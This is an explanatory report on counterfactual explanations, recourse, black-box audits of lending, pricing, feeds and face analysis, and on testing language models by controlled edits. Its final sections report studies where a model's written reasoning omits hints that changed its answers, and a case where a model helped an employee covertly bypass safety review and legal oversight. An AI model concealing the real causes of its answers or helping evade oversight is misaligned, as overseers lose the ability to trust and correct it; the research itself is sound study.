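How close a change is mathematically to a person's current situation is a poor guide to whether they would prefer it. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), participants chose which of two changes they would rather make to get a loan. Standard measures such as closeness matched their preferences poorly, while the paper's own measure predicted them with 84% accuracy. The paper suggests that someone earning $5,000 a month may find a target of $5,500 more intuitive than one of $5,257.29, although the second is closer to their current income.

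### Changes that people cannot make

A higher income is the only one of the three changes the applicant could make soon, provided better-paid work is available. Reaching ten years at the address would take another five. The applicant can't undo a missed payment, so hearing about it helps mainly if the lender's record is wrong.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, distinguish feasible changes, which a person can make, from plausible ones, which describe a realistic case. Search methods handle feasibility by holding inputs such as age fixed. For plausibility, *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019) steers the search towards typical cases that got the desired result. *Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse* (2023) describes another method, FACE, which looks for a path through regions with many real cases. Without such limits, the search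 can exploit quirks of the model. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that for images, the same mathematics produces barely visible changes that completely alter the model's answer.

However, holding an input fixed can hide its influence on the decision. If Wachter and colleagues had excluded race from their search, the two Black students would have heard only that they needed better exam scores. Barocas and colleagues warn that people could then believe the decision depended on things under their control when it largely depended on a trait such as race. An operator can avoid this by running both searches, using the unrestricted one to check the model and the restricted one to advise the applicant.

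Even a feasible change can be easy for one person and very hard for another. A parent with no childcare may be unable to work more hours. To account for this, the lender would have to know about the applicant's family, health and plans. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because the lender would invade people's privacy to respect their autonomy. Offering several changes avoids most of that intrusion, since the applicant can choose one without telling the lender why.

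### Inputs that affect one another

A counterfactual assumes that everything else stays the same, but in practice one change often brings others. Suppose the applicant takes a job in another city that pays €37,500. The higher income adds 15 points, but the move cuts the years at the address from five to zero, which removes 15. The score is still 45, and the lender refuses again. Barocas and colleagues describe the same problem in a model that counts length of employment, where changing jobs to earn more can make the result worse.

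The effect can also help the applicant. If they stay at the same address for two years, it adds six points, and an income of €34,500 is enough. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a bank that adds a person's salary to five times their savings and lends if the total is at least $225,000. Someone with a $75,000 salary and $25,000 in savings falls $25,000 short. The ordinary counterfactual would be a salary of $100,000. But if this person saves 30% of any extra pay, a raise to $85,000 is enough, because it also adds $3,000 in savings.

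Karimi and colleagues therefore propose searching for the set of actions that takes the least effort, instead of the nearest approved case. A causal model, which describes how inputs affect one another, predicts all the effects of each action. They prove that making the changes in a counterfactual is certain to work only if those changes don't affect other inputs.

Operators rarely have a reliable causal model. Wachter and colleagues argue that building one and explaining it to the public is extremely hard, and that a counterfactual is useful without it. They are right when the aim is to check data for errors, because a clerk who types two missed payments instead of one doesn't also change the applicant's income. Their argument is weaker for advice about the future, and they concede that unexpected links between inputs can undermine such advice.

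### When the model changes

A lender may retrain its model while the applicant is still working towards the target. The nearest counterfactual is especially likely to be invalidated by such a change because it lies only just inside the approved range. If the lender raised its threshold from 60 to 61 points, an applicant who had reached exactly €37,500 would be refused again. An income of €40,000 would score 65 points and still pass, but the applicant would have to earn another €2,500.

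Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured this fragility on four datasets. They trained five small neural networks on each dataset and made 200 altered versions of every network, for example by retraining it on resampled data or changing its architecture. They checked how many counterfactuals for the original network still worked on the altered versions. The table shows results for four methods on the home-equity credit application and breast tumour data. Distance is the average change per input, measured in median absolute deviations.

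| Method | Still valid, credit data | Distance, credit data | Still valid, tumour data | Distance, tumour data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 52% | 0.44 | 68% | 1.16 |
| APΔS, which tests small random changes to the weights | 95% | 0.36 | 59% | 0.69 |
| BetaRCE, which tests retrained models | 98% | 0.92 | 97% | 1.86 |
| RobX, which requires slight variants of the case to pass too | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 1.92 |

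On the credit data, nearly half of the ordinary counterfactuals failed on an altered model, although even retraining on resampled data changed only about 5% of the networks' predictions across the four datasets. Counterfactuals from BetaRCE and RobX remained reliable on all the datasets, but on the credit data they required roughly twice as large a change as the ordinary ones. APΔS also did well on the credit data, with a smaller change, but only 11% of its counterfactuals for the tumour data still worked after the network was retrained from a different random starting point. An operator should therefore test its counterfactuals against the kinds of update it makes to its model.

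Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. *ElliCE* (2026) looks for counterfactuals that work for every model in an approximation of that set, so that the advice still holds if the operator switches from one to another.

Advice can also lead to a model update that makes the advice useless. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that selects software engineers for interview partly by their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active, many will use tools that post automatically. Activity then stops indicating skill, and the company's next model no longer uses it. Advice to earn a relevant degree is safer, because the degree makes people better engineers.

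König and colleagues tested counterfactual advice with a model that predicts first-year college grades. They retrained the model on data in which a third of the cases came from applicants who had followed the advice. After retraining, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% among people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals, but it did not fall among those advised to change only causes of good grades. The researchers had assumed that changing a mere sign of ability was easier than changing a cause, so the test shows how badly such advice can fail but doesn't measure how often it fails. Limiting advice to causes also requires causal knowledge, which operators often lack.

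Wachter and colleagues suggest that the operator agree by contract either to give the better result to anyone who meets the stated conditions within a fixed period, or to keep using the old model for that person. The lender might promise the loan at €37,500 if the applicant reapplies within a year with nothing else changed. This puts the risk of an update on the lender, which decides when to update. Lenders may resist, because they would have to honour the promise even if they had since learned that such borrowers often default.

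### Explaining a decision and advising a person

The main reason for the applicant's refusal may differ from the smallest change that would reverse it. Compared with the typical approved applicant, missed payments contributed most to the refusal, but the smallest change is a higher income when income is scaled by a median absolute deviation of €10,000. Barocas and colleagues point out that a person may want to know the main reason in order to judge whether the refusal was justified, and the smallest change in order to plan. A lender that gives only a counterfactual may leave out the factor that counted most against the applicant.

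Counterfactuals are not always the best basis for planning. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) compares them with "reason codes", a ranked list of the inputs that mattered most. The analysis covered 100 people who played career counsellors for students rejected for an internship. A simple model made the decisions using four skills, and participants chose up to four courses for each student to take before reapplying. They earned a bonus if the student succeeded, and a larger one if it happened sooner.

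The success rates were almost the same, at 78.5% with counterfactuals and 77.2% with reason codes. But when the courses in the counterfactual took three semesters and another successful combination took only two, successful plans averaged 2.90 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.47 with reason codes. Most participants followed the counterfactual closely, even when the timetable made it a poor plan. Still, 74% said they preferred counterfactuals.

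In a later experiment, showing two counterfactuals led to more successes than showing reason codes, but plans still took longer when the timetable conflicted with the advice. This result supports offering refused people several options, though doing so doesn't fully solve the problem that the operator doesn't know all of their circumstances.

The participants were planning for invented students and for bonuses of at most ten cents, so real applicants might weigh the options more carefully. The reason codes were also unusually useful, because Upadhyay and colleagues ranked the skills by the model's weights. An American-style list based on distance from an average doesn't show which improvement would add the most points.

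## How can outsiders test a system for unfair or faulty decisions by querying it?

Outsiders have to submit many cases and compare the results to learn whether a lender refuses some groups more readily than others, or how often its system makes mistakes. An accurate explanation of one refusal doesn't show either.

### Paired tests

A paired test submits two cases that differ in only one trait. Economists first used the method on human employers, answering job advertisements with matched fictitious applications under white-sounding or Black-sounding names and comparing callback rates. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the most famous of these studies in 2004, according to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a survey of tests for hiring software. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) applied the idea to software, treating discrimination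 as a kind of bug that testers can look for by changing inputs.

Economists testing employers for discrimination needed large numbers of applications because an employer might treat the same application differently on different days. Many models, however, always return the same output for the same input. If two loan applications to such a model differ only in nationality and only one is approved, that pair is enough to prove that nationality changed the result in that case.

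Suppose the lender also recorded nationality and took two points off the score of foreign applicants. A tester submits the refused applicant's details twice, once as a citizen and once as a foreigner. If the lender returns scores, this first pair of queries reveals the penalty, because the scores are 45 and 43. If it returns only decisions, both answers are "refused", because the penalty changes the decision only for people who would otherwise score at least 60 but less than 62. With an income of €37,500, for example, the same applicant would score 60 as a citizen and get the loan, but would be refused as a foreigner with a score of 58.

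A paired test can find no difference even when a system disadvantages a group. The lender's original formula ignores nationality, so both members of every pair get the same score, but the three points per year at an address still disadvantage recent immigrants. To detect this, the tester has to compare realistic applicants from each group, including their different histories. The trait can also reach the model through an input that the tester didn't change. *Counterfactual Bias Testing* cites a 2018 news report that an internal Amazon recruiting tool had learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". A tester who changed only the applicant's first name could have missed this.

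Testers can also make the opposite mistake and read too much into a difference. A name can suggest social class or age as well as ethnic origin, so different results for two names do not prove that ethnic origin was the reason. Using many names for each group reduces this problem but does not remove it.

### Counting the pairs

Testers need statistics when chance affects the results, or when they want to know whether a pattern extends beyond the cases they submitted. Suppose another lender's staff review every score before deciding, and a tester submits 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except that one applicant is a citizen and the other is a foreigner. In 910 pairs, both applicants get the same answer. In 60 pairs, only the citizen gets the loan, and in 30, only the foreigner does.

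The 910 pairs that agree don't show which group the lender favours. If nationality made no difference, the other 90 should split about evenly, like 90 tosses of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split. With *b* pairs favouring only the first member and *c* favouring only the second, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

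If nationality made no difference, chance would produce a value of 10 or more only about once in 600 such tests, a p-value of about 0.002. This is strong evidence of unequal treatment, but the p-value does not measure the size of the effect. The citizens' approval rate is three percentage points higher.

With a sixth as many pairs and the same proportions, the split would be 10 to 5. The statistic would be 25/15, or about 1.7, and chance alone would produce a value that large about one time in five. An operator that runs a small test and finds "no significant difference" therefore has little evidence that the system is fair. Testing many traits can produce false positives, because a tester who checks 20 traits that don't affect the decision should expect about one to have a p-value below the usual cut-off of 0.05 by chance.

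The three percentage points also depend on which applicants the tester invented. If the first lender's two-point penalty is the only difference, the share of pairs with different answers equals the share of invented citizens who score from 60 up to 62. A tester who invents mostly wealthy applicants will find almost no such pairs. *P2NIA* (2025) shows, in theory and with an example, that an auditor who doesn't know what the operator's real population looks like gets a biased estimate of the model's fairness. It proposes an audit in which the operator cooperates.

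### Faults that random queries miss

Suppose a fault in the lender's software affects one application in 10,000. A random query has a 0.9999 probability of missing it, so the probability that 1,000 random queries all miss it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905. The tester therefore has only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 queries.

If *n* random queries produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. A system that passes 1,000 random queries could therefore still fail on nearly three in every thousand applications.

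Because random testing is slow, testers use adversarial queries, which are inputs chosen to expose a failure. To find such inputs, testers need some sign that they are getting closer to a failure. In the example of the two-point penalty, a tester who sees the scores 45 and 43 can raise the income in both applications until one score is above 60 and the other below. If the lender returns only decisions, the tester has less guidance in finding a first failure. Finding more is then easier, because small changes to a failing case often produce others.

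*Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey with the same title as the earlier paper by Galhotra and colleagues, describes most such searches as having two phases. A global phase looks across the whole range of inputs for pairs that get different results when only the sensitive trait changes. A local phase then alters the other inputs of each pair it found, to discover more. *Search-Based Fairness Testing* (2023) compares tools that do this in different ways:

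- Aequitas starts from random inputs and then explores the neighbourhood of each discriminatory case.
- ExpGA uses local explanations to pick starting cases where the sensitive trait seems likely to matter, and then varies them with a genetic algorithm.
- ADF follows the model's gradients, so an outsider with only black-box access cannot use it directly.

Another approach is to train a second model to predict which situations will make the first one fail, then test the first model in those situations. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) tried this on AI agents in two simulated tasks and found failures with 198 and 3,100 times fewer trials than random testing. For one of the agents, reliably finding a single failure by random testing could take more resources than training the agent did. However, the second model learns from examples of failure, so an outsider who has seen none has little to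 train it on.

A failure found by guided search proves that a fault exists but doesn't show how common it is. If the tester picks only pairs with scores from 60 up to 62, the lender will treat every pair unequally, even though few real applicants may lose a loan because of the penalty. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) states the goal of such testing as finding as many distinct discriminatory cases as possible, so the number found depends largely on how long and how well the tester searched.

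To estimate how common the fault is, the tester has to correct for which cases the search tested. If 3% of foreign applicants would score in that narrow band without the penalty, then 3% of them are refused a loan because of it. The 3% has to come from data on real applicants, which usually only the operator has. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* also used its predictor to estimate failure rates, but it tested agents in a simulation, where testers know how often each situation arises.

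A model can give some wrong answers without being faulty. It should be wrong in one in ten of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) therefore compares the number of errors a search found in image classifiers with the number expected from the classifiers' reported confidence. The search found more errors than expected, which is better evidence of a problem than a list of mistakes alone.

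### Gender Shades and its aftermath

A tester who knows the correct answers can compare error rates across groups without matched pairs. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this in *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit of commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. They assembled pictures of members of parliament with a fairly even mix of men and women and of lighter and darker skin. About 80% of the faces in an existing government benchmark had lighter skin, so a program could do well on it while failing on people with darker skin.

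All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates from 20.8% to 34.7%, according to the results page of MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project. For lighter-skinned men, Microsoft's error rate was 0.0% and IBM's was 0.3%. The overall error rates, about 6% to 12%, did not show this difference.

The researchers sent their results to the companies before naming them in public, and all three released new versions within about seven months. A repeat of the test in August 2018 found that the gap between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. The companies did not have the test photographs, so they could not have just corrected the answers for those pictures. Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of the darker-skinned women. That fits the view that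 public naming pushed the other three to act, although five companies in all are too few to prove it.

IBM and Microsoft later went further. IBM stopped making facial recognition software, and Microsoft announced that it would retire gender classification from faces, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. By then there was also wide public opposition to facial surveillance, so the audit alone does not explain these decisions.

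### When the auditor has to be a customer

IBM, Microsoft and Face++ sold access to their face-analysis programs, so anyone could submit photographs. Shops, social networks and employers seldom offer such access. Without it, auditors pose as users, recruit real users, or collect records that users already have. Auditors can learn more about what causes a system's decisions when they control more of the test.

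| Design | What the auditor controls | What it can establish about cause |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test | Every input that the auditor submits | Whether the changed input altered the result |
| Test accounts that imitate users | Each account's location, history and behaviour | Whether the difference in behaviour altered what the system showed |
| Volunteers making the same request at once | The request and, roughly, the time | Whether people get different results, but often not why |
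| Records donated by users | Nothing, because the events are past | Patterns and changes over time, with several possible causes |

The operator could run a stronger test than any of these by randomly assigning real users to different versions of its system. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes that such experiments are rare and depend on the platform being willing to run them. X and Meta have run them on their feeds.

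### Prices for the same groceries and the same ride

In September 2025, volunteers in the United States opened the grocery service Instacart at the same time, selected the same store and put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts. The think tank Groundwork Collaborative ran this experiment with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the news outlet More Perfect Union, and reported the results in *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). Of the 437 people who sent in prices, 193 submitted files that were complete and correct enough to analyse, covering five tests at Target and Safeway stores.

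Instacart showed more than one price for 74% of the items, and the highest price for those items averaged 13% above the lowest. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington had five prices between $3.99 and $4.79. The shoppers also fell into groups that saw identical prices for the whole basket. One Target in Minnesota had seven such groups. Glitches or changing stock are unlikely to produce such neat groups, so the pattern suggests a deliberate price test.

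The researchers then checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart predicted the prices, and found no meaningful link. Instacart replied that it assigned customers to the tests at random, used no personal or demographic data in them, and showed most customers the standard price. The findings are consistent with random assignment, but 193 shoppers across five stores are too few to rule out modest differences between groups.

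Groundwork Collaborative's best-known figure, its estimate that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, is less well supported than its main finding. The figure is 7% of what Instacart estimates such a household spends on groceries annually. A household would lose that much only if it always got the highest prices instead of the lowest. Instacart says it assigned prices at random, and if so, many families would sometimes pay more and sometimes less.

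Instacart ended the retailers' price tests on 22 December, about two weeks after publication, but still let its partners test promotions and discounts. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* also cites a report that the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, had opened an investigation.

Ride prices are harder to compare because they can change within seconds. For Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026), 174 volunteers checked Uber and Lyft prices. They looked up 30 of the routes remotely, generally within six minutes of one another, and the median gap between the highest and lowest groups of prices on those routes was 42.4%. On one Lyft route in Atlanta, 37 volunteers recorded a price in the same minute, and most saw either about $12.93 or $14.99 before discounts.

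Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) replies that these were different trips, because demand, traffic and the nearest driver had changed between requests. The screenshots give times only to the minute, and the app holds a price for a while after showing it, so two people could have requested prices at different moments and still submitted screenshots from the same minute. Both companies add that a burst of requests from volunteers may itself have looked like rising demand. Experts whom Consumer Reports consulted doubted that a few dozen people could have that effect in large cities.

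Consumer Reports does not dispute the companies' statements that they don't personalise base fares, but it questions whether market conditions alone explain the gaps. The test cannot answer this question because it did not control for the supply of drivers or for exact location. Control pairs, in which two identical accounts on phones side by side request the same ride at the same time, would have helped by showing how much prices vary when the riders do not differ.

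Uber also matched the volunteers' data to its own records and found three mistakes, including one volunteer who had priced rides booked in advance. Consumer Reports removed the faulty prices, and the median gap fell from 49.8% to 42.4%. Uber complained that the measure is very sensitive to outliers, and the seven-point drop from correcting a few errors supports this. By Uber's count, more than 80% of the undiscounted fares in the data it received were within 5% of the median for their route.

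### A true price difference with a disputed cause

An audit can show that one input affects a decision without showing why. Motor Finance Online describes how BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, requested car insurance quotes for 6,000 English addresses, changing only the driver's address. For a 30-year-old teacher with a Ford Fiesta, quotes averaged £1,975 in one part of Sandwell and £2,796 in a nearby area with a larger ethnic minority population. Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* reports that the two areas had similar official scores for crime and road accidents. The insurers' association replied that the law forbids its members from using ethnicity to set prices.

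The test showed that address changes the price, but not whether insurers charged more than the risk justified, because outsiders don't have the claims data. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, does have such data, and its staff studied the question using records of 6.1 million policies. In *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues found a difference of almost £300 in Luton, where 43% of residents are from ethnic minorities. After they accounted for expected claims, age, type of policy and similar factors, £28 of the difference remained, on a premium of £627.

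This is good evidence that most of the difference follows the insurers' costs. It does not explain why claims are higher in those areas, and Barakov and colleagues call their analysis descriptive, not causal. They also lacked the insurers' full algorithms, so they could not explain the remaining £28. People in those areas still pay the full difference, and whether that is fair is a separate question from whether insurers price the risk correctly.

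### Feeds and job advertisements

A social media feed responds to what a person has already watched, so a single query reveals little about it. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, used test accounts, often called sock puppets, whose viewing histories they controlled. Every week for 27 weeks, they set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each account watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party and then scrolled through TikTok's recommendations for six days.

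The accounts that had watched Republican videos received about 11.5% more content from their own side than those that had watched Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the other side than the Republican accounts did, and much of it attacked Democrats. Differences in likes, shares and follower counts did not explain the skew.

Because the researchers chose the videos each account started with, they can attribute the difference between the feeds to those videos, but not to party alone. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that its Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and its Democratic ones to officeholders, so the style of the videos may have contributed. The researchers also can't say whether TikTok designed the skew or whether it arose from the videos available and people's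 reactions to them. Only 323 of the 567 runs were usable, because phones lost their connection or TikTok detected the accounts as automated.

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) comes closer to a paired test. It copies a TikTok account after an initial run, so the copies share one history and differ only in their later activity. A tester can then press "Not Interested" on certain videos in one copy and do nothing in the other. The paper cautions that the button's effect, even if measurable, may be smaller than users expect.

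An auditor can also keep the input fixed and look at who receives the output. Global Witness, a campaign group, posted real job advertisements on Facebook without targeting either sex. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the advertisement for mechanics, and women 95% of those who saw the one for nursery nurses. The split must therefore have arisen in Facebook's delivery of the advertisements. The figures do not show whether the system used gender directly or inferred interest from people's past clicks.

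That distinction matters less under the law on indirect discrimination, which covers practices that disadvantage one group even if they appear neutral. According to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found prohibited indirect discrimination in 2025, after a complaint by Global Witness and a Dutch foundation. France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, reached a similar conclusion in October. Meta, Facebook's owner, rejected the French ruling, as Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports.

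### Records that users already have

Uber drivers can request their own records under data protection law, although they cannot submit invented trips to see what the company would pay. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) combined the records of 258 British drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. Each driver's request typically produced 40 to 45 files from Uber's systems, including details that no passenger or driver sees in the app.

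Uber introduced "dynamic" pricing in London in early 2023. It had previously set fares by time and distance and kept a fixed percentage. Under dynamic pricing, the passenger's price and the driver's pay varied separately. The researchers found that Uber's typical share rose, and that it reached 50% on some trips. BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* reports that the typical share went from about 25% to 29%, and that drivers' hourly income fell from more than £22 to just over £19. Drivers also spent more time waiting for work without pay.

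Uber told the BBC that it did not recognise the figures and that its average weekly share had been stable for several years. The drivers were volunteers, and those who suspected they were losing money may have been more likely to join. Comparing the periods before and after the change also cannot separate the effect of the new pricing from that of anything else that happened in 2023, such as a change in the number of drivers. But the trip records came from Uber itself, so errors like those that affected the ride-price screenshots are much less likely. Uber could test the finding by publishing the same calculation for all its British drivers.

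## Can a language model's behaviour be explained by querying it?

A loan form has a fixed list of inputs, so a tester can change one and keep the rest the same. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model, which takes text and generates text in reply. Each applicant now sends a letter about their finances, and the model replies "approve" or "refuse" with a paragraph of reasons. Outsiders can still query this system, but they have to test it differently.

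### Free text and hidden instructions

Any word in the applicant's letter could affect the model's decision, as could its tone or a spelling mistake, so nobody can list all the inputs in advance. LIME can delete words at random and record how the model's output changes. But deleting "never" from "I have never missed a payment" reverses the meaning, so the altered letter describes a very different applicant.

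The output also varies between runs. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the program that runs it usually picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At zero, the program always picks the most likely option. Even then, two runs can differ because the many components that run a model are not strictly repeatable, as Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bias in the Tails*.

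Small changes in wording can have large effects on a model's output. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because of the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy.

Operators usually add their own instructions, called the system prompt, which users don't see. The lender's prompt might tell the model to be cautious with people who have moved recently. An applicant who tried the same letter on the developer's public service would be testing a system without that instruction. In one case Karvonen and colleagues investigated, a model helped an employee covertly bypass safety review and legal oversight. They traced this to a line in the system prompt that told the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". A user who couldn't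 see that line would have had no reason to suspect it.

### Changing one thing and repeating

To make a controlled edit, a tester changes one part of the text and leaves the rest alone. They then collect many replies to each version and compare how often a given result occurs.

Karvonen and colleagues used this method on Gemma-3-27B, a Google model that repeatedly misstated the range of a random number function in a short computer program. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies. The function's two settings were named "max" and "min", but the arithmetic did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 replies, so the misleading names caused most of the errors.

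As with paired tests, detecting a smaller difference takes more repeats. If the lender's model approved a letter in 18 of 30 runs under one name and in 12 of 30 under another, the gap could easily be due to chance.

Karvonen and colleagues automated the search for causes with a second language model, which looks for unexpected behaviour, proposes explanations and runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, for about $1 to $2. The researchers trust the measured effect of each edit more than the second model's explanation of the results, because that explanation may miss other causes.

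They also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity. None helped another model predict which edits would change the behaviour any better than it could from reading the conversation alone. The tools could not alter the internals, so the result doesn't cover everything an insider could do. But it suggests that someone who wants to know whether a phrase mattered should start by changing the phrase.

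### Changing the name on a CV

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited 14 language models as recruiters. They created pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender, but gave one a name typical of white Americans and the other a name typical of Black Americans. They gave each model one candidate at a time, with a real US job advertisement, and required a "yes" or "no" answer on whether to offer a phone interview. They tested each model on 24,024 pairs.

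The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. It selected only the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the other candidate in 443. McNemar's statistic is about 186, so chance cannot plausibly explain the gap.

Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, but ten of the twelve later models in the gender test favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

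Gao and colleagues suggest that developers changed how they train models after 2023. That is plausible, but Gao and colleagues tested only one older model, which is weak evidence for a trend. They also ran each candidate only once, at temperature zero. Any remaining randomness would add disagreements in both directions about equally, so it can't explain a split of 953 to 443, though it could explain the result in any individual pair.

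Nghiem and colleagues separated the effect of a name from chance by running every version of each CV twice. Four models wrote 982,656 short summaries of CVs bearing names associated with eight combinations of race and gender. The researchers measured how many words two summaries shared when the name was the same and when it was different. The overlap was slightly smaller when the names differed, so names had an effect beyond random variation.

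The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same. The effect appeared mainly in a minority of extreme cases and in the last sentence of each summary, which assessed the candidate's fit for the job. No group consistently gained or lost, so an audit that compared group averages could find nothing wrong even though a particular candidate might have got a better assessment under another name.

Results also depend on what the model has to produce. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering men and women from six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. All five gave the male versions higher average salaries in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%. By contrast, most of the later models in the interview audit favoured women.

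However, the two audits differ in their edits as well as their questions. The male versions in the salary audit also contained words such as "decisive", and the female versions contained words such as "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate for three of four models in the ordinary role, but for only one of four in the senior role. Part of the original gap therefore came from the descriptions.

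A language model can give different answers when prompts signal the same group in different ways. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which the size and direction of the bias depended on the cue. It also cites a study by Vohra and Ravikiran that changed only names in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction, and switching between ratings and rankings mattered about as much as changing the names. A claim that a language model is biased or fair is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt, the cue and the kind of output.

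### Testing the model's own explanation

An applicant can also ask the lender's model why it refused the loan. The reply will usually sound sensible, but it is also generated text and may not describe what produced the refusal. Some models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. There are two common ways to test either kind of explanation.

One way to test a model's stated reasons is to change the true cause of its answer and check whether the reasons change too. For example, changing the name on a loan application might turn a refusal into an approval. If the stated reasons include only income and missed payments, they omit the name, which changed the decision.

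One way to test a model's explanation of its answer is to check whether someone who reads the explanation can predict the model's answers to altered questions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim, with the explanation that "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

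*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for self-explanations. It notes, for example, that asking a model for an explanation can make its answers less accurate. Because the request changes the prompt, a tester should also record the model's answers when no explanation is requested.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the first kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added misleading features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or a suggestion from a supposed authority. These features changed the models' answers but were not mentioned in the written reasoning.

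In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had influenced the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He gave them 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. For example, one hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, and another attributed it to the model itself in an earlier conversation. Hints in the text changed the answer to the wrong option in 10,276 cases. In 69.7% of these cases, a judge model found that the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

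The table shows five of the models. The last two columns come from a cruder keyword count, which picks up any mention of the hint.

| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint | Keywords in the reasoning | Keywords in the visible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
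| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The rate of acknowledgement in the reasoning also depended on the type of hint. It was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key and 35.5% for those that appealed to an earlier conversation.

Newer models may be somewhat better at acknowledging hints. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored higher than the older DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored higher than its predecessor QwQ-32B, at 56.3%. But the 2026 rates are not comparable with those from 2025. DeepSeek-R1 went from 39% to 74.8%, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A different scoring method raised the overall rate in his study from 69.7% to 82.6% on the same replies. There is strong evidence that reasoning often omits a cause, but no reliable single figure for how often.

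*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An incomplete account can be true, but it is little help to a refused applicant if it omits that their name contributed to the refusal.

### Explanations that help readers predict

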